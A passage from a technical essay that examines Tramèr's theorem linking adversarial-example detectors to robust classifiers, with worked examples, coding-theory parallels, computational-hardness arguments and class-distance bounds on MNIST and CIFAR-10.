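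Therefore, if the classifier fails on an image at ε/2, the detector fails on the same image at ε. The classifier's failure rate is then at most β. Because the implication holds for each image, the bound also applies to a finite test set. For example, if a detector has 90% robust accuracy with detection on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε, the resulting classifier has at least 90% robust accuracy on those images at ε/2.

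The factor of two comes from the case where the classifier copies a nearby label. The attacker and the search can each change the image by up to ε/2, and the triangle inequality guarantees that the combined change stays within ε. Some measures of attack size have no such guarantee. An adversarial patch, for example, is a small region of the image that the attacker may fill with any pixels, and researchers usually measure its size by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. If the attacker puts a patch in one corner and the search then changes a patch in the opposite corner, no single small patch covers both changes. A detector that withstands any one patch might fail on the resulting image, so Tramèr leaves patches as an open problem.

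### An example on a line

To illustrate the construction, suppose each image is a single number and the distance between two images is their absolute difference. The only image of class A is at 0, and the only image of class B is at 10. The detector accepts everything from −1 to 1 as A and everything from 9 to 11 as B, and rejects the rest.

With a budget of ε = 8, an attacker who starts at 0 can reach any number from −8 to 8. The detector accepts only those between −1 and 1, and it labels them A, which is correct. An attacker who starts at 10 can reach 2 to 18, where the detector accepts only 9 to 11, correctly as B. The detector is therefore robust at 8 on both images. The theorem promises a classifier that is right at distance 4, and this is what the construction does with various inputs:

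| Input | Detector | Accepted inputs within 4 | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | accepts as A | no search | A |
| −4 | rejects | −1 to 0, all A | A |
| 4 | rejects | 0 to 1, all A | A |
| 5 | rejects | 1 (A) and 9 (B) | A or B |
| 6 | rejects | 9 to 10, all B | B |

An attack of size 4 on class A can move the input anywhere from −4 to 4, and the classifier still answers A throughout that range. By symmetry, it answers B from 6 to 14. The point 5 is outside the guaranteed distance for both classes. There the search reaches the edges of both accepted regions, and the answer depends on which edge it finds first.

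Suppose the detector also wrongly accepted the number 6 as B. Given the input 4, the search could land on 6 and the classifier would answer B, even though an attacker could reach 4 by moving class A's image by only 4. This doesn't contradict the theorem. Since 6 is within 8 of class A's image, the flawed detector wouldn't be robust at 8.

The example also shows that no general guarantee can exceed half of ε. If the accepted regions shrink to the two points 0 and 10, the detector is robust at any budget below 10, such as 9.9. But no classifier can be correct at distance 5 for both classes, because the number 5 is that far from each point and can have only one label. A general guarantee of even 51% of ε, which is about 5.05 here, would therefore be false.

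### Detecting and correcting errors in codes

The same factor of two appears in coding theory, in Hamming's (1950) *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*. Hamming was motivated by a pair of relay computers that Bell Laboratories had built for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds. Two or three of their 8,900 relays failed on a typical day. The machines checked themselves, so a failure did not produce a wrong answer, but it often stopped the computation, and nobody was there at night or on weekends to restart it. Hamming wanted machines that could correct errors as well as detect them.

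A code is a set of permitted strings of digits, called codewords, and the distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. A code whose only codewords are 00000 and 11111 has distance 5. If 00011 arrives and at most two digits can have changed, the sender must have sent 00000, because 11111 would need three changes. If up to four digits can have changed, either codeword is possible, and the receiver knows only that an error occurred. A code with distance 5 can therefore detect up to four errors or correct up to two.

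Rudra and Pfetsch (2007), in *Error Correction and Distance*, prove the general rule with a decoder that picks the codeword nearest to the received string. Suppose the sender transmits c₁, at most t errors occur, and the decoder picks a different codeword, c₂. Then c₂ is at least as close to the received string as c₁ is, so both are within t of it and, by the triangle inequality, within 2t of each other. This is impossible if all codewords are at least 2t + 1 apart. The same code detects up to 2t errors, since that many changes cannot turn one codeword into another.

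Tramèr's construction treats a clean image as a codeword and an attacked image as a garbled message. The classifier can use any accepted input within ε/2 of the image it receives. It could also always choose the nearest accepted input, as a decoder chooses the nearest codeword, and then it would not need to know ε. Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance r to x̂. If the detector accepts x, the nearest accepted input is at most r from x̂ and so at most 2r from x. When r is at most ε/2, this is within the detector's robustness radius, ε.

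Hamming also noticed that a designer can trade correction for detection. A code with distance 5 can correct two errors, correct one while detecting up to three, or detect up to four without correcting any. The example on the line has the same trade-off. A detector that accepts and labels everything within r of each class's image, and rejects the rest, gives correct labels for changes up to r and is robust with detection at any budget below 10 − r. The detector in the example has r = 1. With a larger r, it would reject fewer slightly altered inputs but withstand only smaller attacks.

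The parallel with error-correcting codes is weaker for speed. Hamming chose codewords that make correction quick. In a seven-digit code that corrects one error, the receiver runs three parity checks, each of which tests whether certain digits contain an even number of ones. The results, read as a binary number, give the position of the error. If the fifth digit has changed, the checks give 101, which is 5. The images that a neural network accepts were not designed to have such a structure, so the classifier has to search for an accepted image.

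For a CIFAR-10 detector with an l∞ budget of 8/255, the search covers changes of up to 4/255. Each of the 3,072 colour values can then take up to nine settings, which gives about 10^2931 images. Gradient methods are far faster than trying them all, but with a deep network they may miss an accepted image. The classifier would lose accuracy where the search finds nothing, but any accepted image it did find would still have the right label, provided that the detector is robust at x. If the search found an accepted image with a wrong label, that image would be an adversarial example against the detector, within its claimed budget.

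### Turning a classifier into a detector

Tramèr also proves the converse. One can turn a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 into a detector whose clean risk and robust risk with detection at ε are both at most β. The detector runs the classifier on its input x̂, then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for a point that the classifier labels differently. If there is one, the detector rejects x̂. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's label for x̂.

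If the classifier is robust at an untouched image x for distance ε/2, it gives the correct label to every input within that distance. The search therefore finds no disagreement, and the detector accepts x with the correct label.

For attacked images, suppose the detector accepts some x̂ within ε of x and gives it a wrong label ŷ. Because it accepted, the classifier must answer ŷ everywhere within ε/2 of x̂. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both:

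$$x^*=\frac{x+\hat{x}}{2}.$$

The classifier outputs the wrong label ŷ at x\*, which is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust at x either.

Tramèr states this theorem, like the first, for an arbitrary metric, but this step needs a point halfway between two images. The l2 and l∞ norms always provide one when pixels can take any value between 0 and 1, but some metrics do not. Suppose distance is the number of pixels changed and the attacker may change one. No other image is within distance 1/2, so every classifier that is right on clean images is robust at that distance. The detector built from it never rejects anything, so an attacker who can fool the classifier by changing one pixel also fools the detector. This limitation hardly affects the comparison with published detectors, since those papers mostly use l2 and l∞.

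On the line, a simple classifier answers A below 5 and B from 5 upwards. With ε = 8, the detector built from this classifier rejects every input within 4 of a point with the other label, so it accepts numbers below 1 as A and numbers from 9 upwards as B. This is almost the detector from the earlier example, but it also accepts extreme numbers such as −100, which are far from the boundary between the classes.

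Conversely, a robust classifier can be turned into a robust detector, but with lower clean accuracy. The detector labels an untouched image correctly only if the classifier gives the correct label at every point within ε/2, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 classifier labels 900 of 1,000 untouched photographs correctly and 790 of them robustly at 4/255, which would match the robustness record of 2021. The resulting detector would be robust with detection on at least 790 images at 8/255, but it would reject 110 untouched photographs that the classifier labels correctly. A certified classifier can quickly approximate the search over points within ε/2, but the detector would then reject even more images because the classifier sometimes fails to find a proof.

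Turning a robust classifier into a detector doesn't require this extra computation. A detector with 95% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy with detection would yield a classifier with at least 95% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy. Turning that classifier back into a detector would guarantee only 90% for each. Tramèr therefore calls the two problems nearly equivalent if one disregards computation.

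### Which limits apply to detectors too

The theorem also extends limits on classifiers to detectors. Suppose every classifier with clean risk at most α, however slow, has robust risk at least β at distance ε. Then no detector can have clean risk at most α and robust risk below β at distance 2ε, because it would yield a classifier that violates this limit.

If no robust classifier exists at distance ε, the theorem rules out robust detectors at 2ε, because it halves the distance when going from detector to classifier. Tramèr's paper has ε/2 instead of 2ε, which seems to be a slip. In the example on the line, no classifier can be right on both classes at distance 5, but a detector works at distance 8. That detector could not exist if the classifier result ruled out robust detectors at 2.5.

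One limit of this kind is a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues proved. *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Dohmatob, 2019) describes the task used in the proof. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals Y 70% of the time and −Y otherwise. Each of the many remaining features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηY and variance 1, where η is small. Any one of these remaining features predicts the label poorly, but together they can predict it almost perfectly.

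An attacker who may change every feature by 2η can move the means from ηY to −ηY, so that the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. A classifier that relies on them will now give the wrong answer. If it has a clean error of δ, a short calculation shows that its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\,\delta.$$

With 99% clean accuracy, δ is 0.01 and robust accuracy is at most about 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the 70% feature avoids this but is wrong on 30% of clean inputs.

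By the reduction, a detector with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy with detection of at most 2.3% at a budget of 4η. For this task, repeating the calculation directly for a detector gives a stronger result, with the same limit at 2η. The attacked features are distributed like clean features of the other class, so a detector that rejected them would also have to reject many clean inputs. The reduction is useful because it gives a limit without reworking the original proof.

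Tramèr's construction also extends limits on training data from robust classifiers to detectors. It turns a trained detector into a classifier robust at half the distance without further training, so the classifier needs no more examples than the detector did. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a synthetic task with two normal distributions, a robust classifier needs more training data than an ordinary one, whatever its computing power. On that task, a detector robust at twice the distance therefore needs at least as much data as the robust classifier.

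*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares known guarantees for how much data is enough to learn a robust classifier, with and without the option to reject inputs. In both cases, the amount grows exponentially with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. These are upper bounds, so either problem may need less data, but they show no gain from rejection alone.

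Palumbo and colleagues let the learner see the unlabelled test inputs, including attacked ones, before it settles on a model. When they combine this with Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier, the data requirement grows only linearly. For data with a margin of 2ε, access to the test inputs alone gives a guarantee against attacks of size ε, and adding rejection extends it to 3ε. Their guarantee applies only if the learner finds a suitable model, which it may not.

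The theorem leaves open the possibility that fast robust detectors exist for tasks where fast robust classifiers do not. Bubeck and colleagues in 2018, and Garg and colleagues in 2020, constructed tasks for which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. A fast robust detector for one of these tasks would yield only a slow robust classifier, which their results do not rule out.

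In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) prove that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification, with a conversion that preserves running time. In their model, a detector flags inputs on which a given classifier may be wrong, while a mitigator supplies its own answers. A mitigator can be turned into a detector by flagging any input where its answer differs from the classifier's, since two different answers cannot both be right if each input has only one correct label. The conversion is fast because a mitigator, as they define it, may still flag an input as suspicious instead of answering it correctly. Tramèr's classifier has to answer every time, and searching for that answer is slow, so the newer result does not close this gap.

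### Checking a claim for plausibility

Tramèr proposes using the theorem to check new detectors. A reader converts the published error rates into a robust accuracy with detection, halves the perturbation budget, and compares the result with the accuracy of the best robust classifier at that smaller distance. The check works for any detector whose paper reports enough numbers, and Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors.

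The idea resembles a rule of thumb from mathematics. Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* includes as one sign an approach that seems to yield "something much stronger and maybe even false" without any discussion of that by its authors. The example is a proof that 3SAT, a hard logic problem, takes exponential time, when the same reasoning would apply to 2SAT, for which fast algorithms exist. A reader can tell that the proof is wrong without finding the faulty line. The detector check is less conclusive, because the classifier that a detector implies may be possible.

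The theorem shows how to build a particular classifier from a network already trained on an ordinary dataset. This is more significant than showing that some robust classifier exists, which most researchers already assume because people easily recognise slightly altered photographs. When the classifier built this way would be far more robust than any other, Tramèr argues that either the detector's designers have made a major breakthrough in robust classification without noticing, or their claim about the detector is mistaken.

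The theorem doesn't show which of the two is correct, but Tramèr has reasons to suspect a mistake. The implied classifier differs from existing ones mainly in how much computation it uses on each input, and nobody knows how to get that much robustness from extra computation, though whether it is possible is debatable. Robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but it falls short on images the network has not seen. Many of the detectors are also simple, applying a standard statistical test to a network's features, and comparably simple ideas for robust classifiers, such as compressing or denoising the image, have failed.

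A detector that passes the check may still be weak. One whose rates imply a classifier with 50% robust accuracy at 4/255 would raise no suspicion, even if a better attack could reduce that accuracy to zero. A robust detector may also fail the check, and Tramèr asks designers who believe they have one to claim the breakthrough in classification openly and to expect other researchers to examine it as closely as any other claim of that size.

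## The case that detection can still be easier than classification

A detector that fails Tramèr's plausibility check may still work. Its designer could accept the theorem and still argue that the implied classifier might take longer than a lifetime to label one image. Practical classifiers would then be a poor standard of comparison, no matter how long researchers have worked on them.

### When the search is too hard

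When the detector rejects an image, Tramèr's classifier has to find a nearby image that the detector accepts. This search can take impractically long even when recognising an acceptable image is easy. For example, suppose every genuine image carried a digital signature computed from its pixels. A detector could quickly check the signature and reject any image that didn't match it, but forging a signature without the secret key would be impractical. To label a rejected image, Tramèr's classifier would have to search the surrounding images for one with a valid signature, which could take far too long if the attacker had changed many pixels.

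Garg and colleagues (2020) built a learning task on this idea. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) explain that attackers in this task must supply a valid signature, so attackers with limited computing power can't fool the model in a practical amount of time. Tramèr cites the task as one where learning a robust classifier is hard, but on Marro and Lombardi's account the hardness hinders the attacker.

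Forged signatures exist even if nobody can find them. Robust risk with detection counts every accepted, wrongly labelled point within the budget, so the signature checker may not be robust by that measure. The reduction also fails, because an exhaustive search could find a forgery and return its label. A detector can therefore be safe against every feasible attacker without implying even a slow robust classifier. JTLA has no comparable protection, since an attacker can approximate its neighbour counts with smooth functions and use their gradients to attack it.

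Bubeck and colleagues (2018) instead built a task that is hard for the defender. A robust classifier exists, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no fast learner can find it. The task uses pseudo-random generators, which stretch a short secret into a long string that no fast algorithm can tell from a random one. Degwekar and colleagues (2019) extended this work to tasks where reaching 99% robust accuracy is as hard as recovering a hidden rule from partly wrong answers, a standard hard problem in cryptography.

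In a simplified task with two classes, each input contains its label twice, once in a faint feature and once in a long coded part. An ordinary classifier reads the faint feature, which an attacker can flip with a tiny change, and a robust one would have to break the code. Detection is no easier in this task, because a fast detector that checks whether the two parts match would reveal the label after being run once with each value of the faint feature. Detection can be easier only when checking an input is fast and there are far too many possible originals to check each one.

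### Data or computation

Tramèr doubts that these constructions are very relevant to photographs. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so some efficient process must be robust on natural images. That doesn't mean training can find such a process, but other evidence suggests that today's classifiers lack data more than computing power.

Schmidt and colleagues' result on normal distributions is part of it. A small example shows the mechanism. Take two classes with 10,000 features. Each feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5, and the learner doesn't know which class has the +1 for which feature. The learner reverses the signs of examples from the second class, averages all the training examples, and uses the averages wᵢ as weights. It assigns an input x to the first class if

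$$\sum_i w_i x_i > 0.$$

An attacker who may change every feature by ε can lower this score by ε Σ|wᵢ|.

With a single training example, the weights are mostly noise, but their small useful part adds up over 10,000 features. A clean input from the first class scores about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the learner labels nearly all clean inputs correctly. But the absolute values of the weights add up to about 40,700, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,300, which makes nearly all of the labels wrong. With 100 training examples, much of the noise in the weights averages out, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,000, which is too little to change the labels.

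A faster computer would not have helped the learner with one example, because that example doesn't contain enough information about the class averages.

Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which fits this explanation. The later gains from synthetic training images also fit, though producing and using those images takes a lot of computation.

Tramèr accepts that much larger networks or an exhaustive search over network designs might do better, but these would use the extra computation during training. The implied classifier uses extra computation only when classifying an image, and its detector is an ordinary trained network, so this classifier is presumably weaker than one that could also use unlimited computation in training.

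I find this a persuasive reason for suspicion, but it isn't a proof. Schmidt's task is artificial, and perfect training accuracy doesn't show what a long search could do with a new photograph. There is also newer evidence that computing after the input arrives can help. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, a later version of the paper on detection and mitigation, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that this can make a defence stronger than any model published in advance for some generative tasks, where many different outputs may be right. The proof uses a constructed task and several cryptographic tools, so it may not carry over to classifying photographs.

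If it did carry over, a detector could have a low false-negative rate under worst-case l2 attack even though no practical classifier was comparably robust. Of the arguments for detection considered here, only the computational one could support a claim of such a rate.

### Attacking, training and checking

Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for networks built from sums, multiplication by constants and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These networks can compute any logical formula, so one can rewrite a hard logic puzzle as a search for an adversarial example. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but most computer scientists believe that finding them can take impractically long.

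Training a robust network is harder still in the worst case. The attacker's question is whether a bad point exists, while the trainer's is whether there are parameters θ for which every point is good:

$$\exists x'\in B(x,\varepsilon):\ f(x')\neq f(x), \qquad \exists\theta\ \forall x'\in B(x,\varepsilon):\ f_\theta(x')=f_\theta(x).$$

Here B(x, ε) is the set of inputs within ε of x. The added "for every" makes the trainer's problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even when the network only has to be robust on one input. Under a standard conjecture, such problems are hard even for a machine that solves NP problems instantly. Marro and Lombardi suggest this helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences.

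Counter-Attack runs an attack on each input as it arrives and flags the input if the attack finds a differently labelled point within ε. Suppose the network labels x correctly and an attacker submits a mislabelled x′ within ε of it. An exact attack starting from x′ will find x or another differently labelled point within ε, so Counter-Attack will flag x′. To evade detection, an attacker with a larger budget needs a mislabelled point whose whole ε-neighbourhood has the same wrong label. Finding one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, whereas running the defence is only as hard as an ordinary attack, so the defender has the easier problem, at least in the worst case.

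Counter-Attack closely resembles Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier, although Tramèr's detector searches only half as far. It also depends on having a robust network. If an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, every clean image that it labels correctly has a differently labelled point within the budget. An exact Counter-Attack would flag all of these images, so it would be useless as a detector even though its false-negative rate would be zero. Marro and Lombardi therefore recommend the method as a complement to robust training.

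Their experiments also suggest that worst-case hardness may matter less in practice. They ran seven quick methods for finding adversarial examples on about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept the closest example found for each image. They then compared its distance with the true minimum from an exact solver, leaving out cases the solver couldn't settle. The distance found by the quick methods exceeded the minimum by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10.

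If quick searches usually come that close, the search inside Tramèr's classifier might also be fast enough to weaken the objection that it takes too long. But these networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and the ordinarily trained ones labelled only 48% to 56% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Finding an image that a detector accepts may also be harder than finding one that a classifier mislabels.

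### Flagging compared with answering

Gluch and colleagues describe a fast conversion between detection and mitigation, but it doesn't remove the computational objection, because a mitigator may flag inputs instead of correcting them. Their attacker also differs from Tramèr's. The defender publishes a classifier and may keep some training information secret. An attacker with limited computing time then sends a batch of inputs, which need not be close to natural ones. A detector must flag the batch if the classifier mislabels too many of the inputs, and must rarely flag a natural batch. A mitigator must meet the same standard, but with its own labels in place of the classifier's.

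Any detector becomes a mitigator if it returns the classifier's labels along with its flag. A mitigator can also be turned into a detector that flags a batch if the mitigator flags it, or if the mitigator and the classifier disagree on more than 4e of the inputs, where e is the permitted error rate. On natural batches each of them is usually wrong on at most 2e of the inputs, so they disagree on at most 4e and the batch passes. If an attack makes the classifier wrong on more than 7e but the two disagree on at most 4e, the mitigator must be wrong on more than 3e, which its guarantee makes unlikely. The equivalence involves no perturbation budget, so it can't confirm or refute a rate measured at a given l2 distance.

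The equivalence fails for generative tasks. Gluch and colleagues construct one that has a mitigator but no detector. After training on K samples, the mitigator collects roughly √K more once the attacker's input has arrived, and this extra data gives the defence its advantage.

### What a rejection costs

The scoring rule also favours detectors, since they may reject even slightly altered images without penalty. In practice, such a rejection can cause problems. For example, if a self-driving car's software rejects an image of a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over.

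*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) penalizes these rejections. Raghuram, a joint first author, had also led the work on JTLA. The paper gives the example of CCAT, which trains a network to have low confidence on adversarial examples and rejects low-confidence inputs. On MNIST at an l∞ budget of 0.4, CCAT rejects 1.8% of clean digits and has 75.5% robust accuracy with detection. But for 99.3% of the test digits, it rejects at least one version perturbed by no more than 0.02.

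Their measure adds a number α between 0 and 1. The detector must correctly label inputs changed by up to αε, and may also reject those changed by between αε and ε. Setting α = 0 gives robust accuracy with detection, and α = 1 gives ordinary robust accuracy. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, CCAT scores 83.2% with α = 0 but only 7.4% with α = 0.05, when it must correctly label inputs changed by up to 0.015.

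For tasks with two classes, Chen and colleagues prove how much rejection can help. Take any classifier and reject every input within δε of its decision boundary, the surface where its label changes. This detector can fail on an image in two ways:

- It rejects a change of at most αε. The boundary is then within (α + δ)ε of the original image.
- It accepts a wrong label at a distance of up to ε. Every point within δε of the accepted input has the same wrong label, so the classifier makes a mistake within (1 − δ)ε of the original.

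The detector therefore fails only where the classifier fails at the larger of these two distances. They are equal when δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives

$$\varepsilon'=\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\varepsilon.$$

For a detector with a budget of 8/255, the classifier has to be robust at 4/255 when α = 0, which is Tramèr's result. It has to be robust at 6/255 when α = 0.5 and at 8/255 when α = 1, where the option to reject no longer helps.

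The reduction from detector to classifier extends in the same way. Suppose the detector must correctly label, without rejecting, every image within αε of the original. If an attacker moves the original by (1 + α)ε/2, a search of radius (1 − α)ε/2 reaches that region and stays within ε of the original. So a detector that rejects fewer small changes implies a classifier that is robust at distances greater than ε/2. Counting these rejections as errors therefore makes a surprising detection claim harder to defend.

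Chen and colleagues also built a detector on this principle. It takes ten PGD steps from each input and rejects the input if the classifier's label changes. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at an l∞ budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy with detection was 57.1% under attacks designed against it. The best of the other methods, which rejected inputs the classifier labelled with low confidence, reached 50.0%. At 16/255 the figures were 21.9% and 15.1%. If every rejection counts as a mistake, the 57.1% falls to at most 45.9%.

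A detector may reasonably beat a classifier at the same perturbation distance because it is allowed to reject inputs. The theorem already accounts for this advantage by comparing the detector with a classifier at half the distance. If a detector's results still look too good after that adjustment, the option to reject can't explain them.

In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove for a two-class problem that letting a classifier abstain cannot improve robustness without worsening performance on unaltered data, however the rejected inputs are chosen. They found the same trade-off numerically on MNIST.

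### Attackers who cannot choose their direction

The gain can be far larger against an attacker limited in direction rather than distance. A tiny change to an image can move its representation inside a network a long way, so *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker move the representation any distance, but only along a random line or within a random subspace.

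A classifier that always assigns a class has to divide the whole input space among the classes. In any large ball around the data, at least one class occupies no more than half of the volume. For most inputs of that class, a long enough move in a random direction has a probability of nearly one half or more of ending in a region assigned to another class, however well separated the classes are.

Abstention changes this. Balcan and colleagues use a detector that finds the nearest training example and returns its label only if it is within a distance τ. To fool the detector, the attacker's line must pass within τ of a training example from a wrong class. If there is one such example, at a distance of 10τ, about one line in 200 comes close enough in three dimensions. The chance falls roughly tenfold with each further dimension. In general, the probability of a successful attack is at most

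$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r\sqrt{1-n_3/n_2}}\right)^{n_2-n_3},$$

where m is the number of training examples, r the distance to the nearest one from another class, n₂ the dimension of the representation, n₃ the dimension of the attacker's subspace and c a constant. The bound requires τ to be much smaller than r. A smaller τ gives more protection but also makes the detector abstain more often.

Tramèr's theorem doesn't rule out detection being easier than classification when the attacker can reach only the points in one random subspace. A classifier that isn't given the subspace may search outside it and find an input that the detector accepts with the wrong label, even though the attacker could not have reached that input.

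JTLA also relies on nearest neighbours, but a worst-case l2 attacker can choose the most damaging direction. The result of Balcan and colleagues supports a claim about weaker attackers. They suggest that it may also model changes to an image's brightness, contrast or rotation.

### Patches and limited attackers

Adversarial patches fall outside the theorem because their usual measure of size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. A detector could therefore be very good at spotting patches without implying that a classifier robust to them exists. Such a detector would be useful against a sticker on a road sign, but would give little reason to expect robustness to an l2 perturbation spread over the whole image.

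Many attackers also lack the knowledge or access of a worst-case attacker. Someone who copies a published attack may not know that a detector is running, and JTLA's good results against the standard CW attack are relevant here. Others can only submit images and watch the response, so thousands of rejected attempts may alert the operator before one succeeds. In some applications, attackers have easier ways to cheat than fooling the image model.

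A detector can be worth running in these settings even if its worst-case robustness is zero, because a particular attacker may never find the inputs that defeat it. A low false-negative rate against such attackers is consistent with Tramèr's proofs, as long as the designer says which attackers the rate covers. That rate doesn't support a claim about every l2 perturbation of length up to 4 or 8.9.

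## Whether the perturbation budget exceeds the distance between classes

Computational hardness can make a surprising detector plausible, but not when the budget lets the attacker replace one natural image with another from a different class. Suppose x is a test image of a 4, z is a test image of a 9, and the distance between them is at most ε. An attacker who starts from x may submit z unaltered. The detector is robust at x only if it rejects z or calls it a 4, but it is correct on z without an attack only if it calls it a 9. It therefore fails on at least one of the two images, however it works and however long it runs.

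This attack needs only a collection of labelled images, with no gradients or knowledge of the detector. A statistical test would also find nothing unusual in z, because it is an ordinary scan of a 9.

### Counting the errors no detector can avoid

To turn this into a bound, join conflicting images in pairs, using each image at most once. Every pair costs at least one error. If the pairs cover a share p of the test set, then

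$$\text{robust accuracy with detection}\leq 1-\frac{p}{2}.$$

If the whole test set can be split into pairs of images that belong to different classes and lie within ε of each other, the score can't exceed 50%. Larger groups can lower this limit further. For example, if ten images, one of each digit, all lie within ε of each other, the detector can be robust on at most one of them.

A detector can reach 50% under a complete pairing only by failing on one clean image in every pair. Published detectors accept and correctly label most clean images, which leaves them worse off. A paired image can be robust only if the detector rejects or mislabels its partner when clean, so the number of robust images among the pairs can't exceed the number of clean images that the detector gets wrong. Writing α for the clean risk, as before,

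$$\text{robust accuracy with detection}\leq \alpha+(1-p).$$

If the pairing is complete, a detector that correctly labels 80% of clean images has a robust accuracy with detection of at most 20%.

For JTLA on MNIST, a false positive rate of up to 20% and a clean error of about 1% give a clean risk of at most 21%. The converted claim of 74% robust accuracy is impossible if pairs cover more than 47% of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, the clean risk is at most 25% and the converted claim is 56%, so pairs would have to cover more than 69% of the photographs to rule it out.

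A detector can be robust on most images even if every image has a conflict. Suppose one oddly written 1 lies within ε of a thousand 7s, and there are no other conflicts. Every 7 has a conflicting image, but only one pair can be formed because every pair would need the same 1. A detector can reject that 1 and be robust on all the 7s.

### The midpoint and the grey image

A classifier faces the same conflict at half the budget. If x and z are at most ε apart, their average lies within ε/2 of both, and the classifier can give it only one label. At least in l2 and l∞, the same pairs therefore conflict for a classifier at ε/2 and a detector at ε. Any error bound computed for classifiers at some budget also holds for detectors at twice that budget.

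For a fixed set of images, the best possible detector and classifier also have the same score. Both are robust on the largest subset in which no two images conflict, and neither can do better without randomness. The detector accepts exactly the images in that subset and rejects everything else, while the classifier gives each image's label to everything within ε/2 of it. This detector has only memorised the images, so it would reject every new one. The score is therefore what the distances between images permit, and it may be far higher than any model can learn to reach.

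The same perturbation budget can limit a classifier much more than a detector. Every MNIST pixel lies between 0 and 1, so it is at most 0.5 from mid-grey. With an l∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can therefore turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. A detector can reject that square, but a classifier has to give it a single label, so the classifier's robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%.

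In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) computed the lowest error any classifier could have on two classes. For l∞ perturbations, this minimum was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, when it jumped to 50%.

To defeat a detector at an l∞ budget of 0.5 by substitution, the attacker needs two natural digits with different labels within 0.5 of each other. The MNIST training set has no such pair. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that the smallest l∞ distance between differently labelled training images is 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212, or about 54/255, on CIFAR-10. The minimum distance between test images and training images of another class was slightly larger on both datasets. The largest l∞ budgets in Tramèr's comparison, 0.5 on MNIST and 26/255 on CIFAR-10, are smaller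 than these distances, so class separation rules out none of the l∞ claims on these datasets.

Yang and colleagues also prove that separation is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Their classifier labels each input with the class of the nearest image. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, an attacker who moves an image by at most r leaves it within r of its own class and at least r from any other, so the label stays the same, except possibly in a tie at exactly r. Based on their measurements, r is about 0.37 on MNIST and 27/255 on CIFAR-10.

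The proof assumes that the classifier knows every image that could occur. With only the training images, the same rule does much worse. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, labelled each unattacked test image by its nearest training image in l2 and got 96.9% right on MNIST but only 35.5% on CIFAR-10. They point out that images of the same class can be much further apart than images of different classes. A photograph of a frog can be well separated from every photograph of a ship and still have a ship as its nearest neighbour.

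### Measured distances in l2

We can infer little about the l2 distance between two images from their l∞ distance, so JTLA's budgets need separate l2 measurements. The table combines two sets of measurements. Park and colleagues state that their pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| l2 distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest two training images with different labels | 2.40 | 2.83 | Park and colleagues |
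| Closest test image and training image with different labels | 2.78 | 2.84 | Park and colleagues |
| Closest training images of two classes, averaged over pairs of classes | 4.18 | 5.06 | Park and colleagues |
| Nearest image of another class, averaged within each class | 4.33 to 7.07 | 8.22 to 10.91 | Dai and colleagues |

The last row, from *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023), is closest to what Tramèr means by the average distance to the nearest image of another class. The averages from Park and colleagues appear to use only the two closest images for each pair of classes, so they understate the distance for a typical image.

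Dai and colleagues do not state their pixel scale, but the other measurements suggest that it is 0–1. If they had divided MNIST pixels by the standard deviation of 0.3081, their average distance of 4.33 for the digit 1 would be only 1.33 on the 0–1 scale, which is less than the smallest distance between any two differently labelled training images. Dividing CIFAR-10 values by about 0.25 leads to the same contradiction.

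The distance from an image to the nearest image of another class, averaged over the ten classes, is about 6.0 on MNIST and 9.5 on CIFAR-10. JTLA's MNIST budget of 8.9 exceeds the average distance for every digit. The largest average is 7.07, for the digit 0.

The average distance doesn't show how many images can be paired, though. With a minimum of 2.4 and an average of 6.0, as many as 55% of the digits could have no image of another class within 8.9. The real distances are surely less skewed, but finding how many images can be paired requires computing the pairing.

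### The lowest possible error

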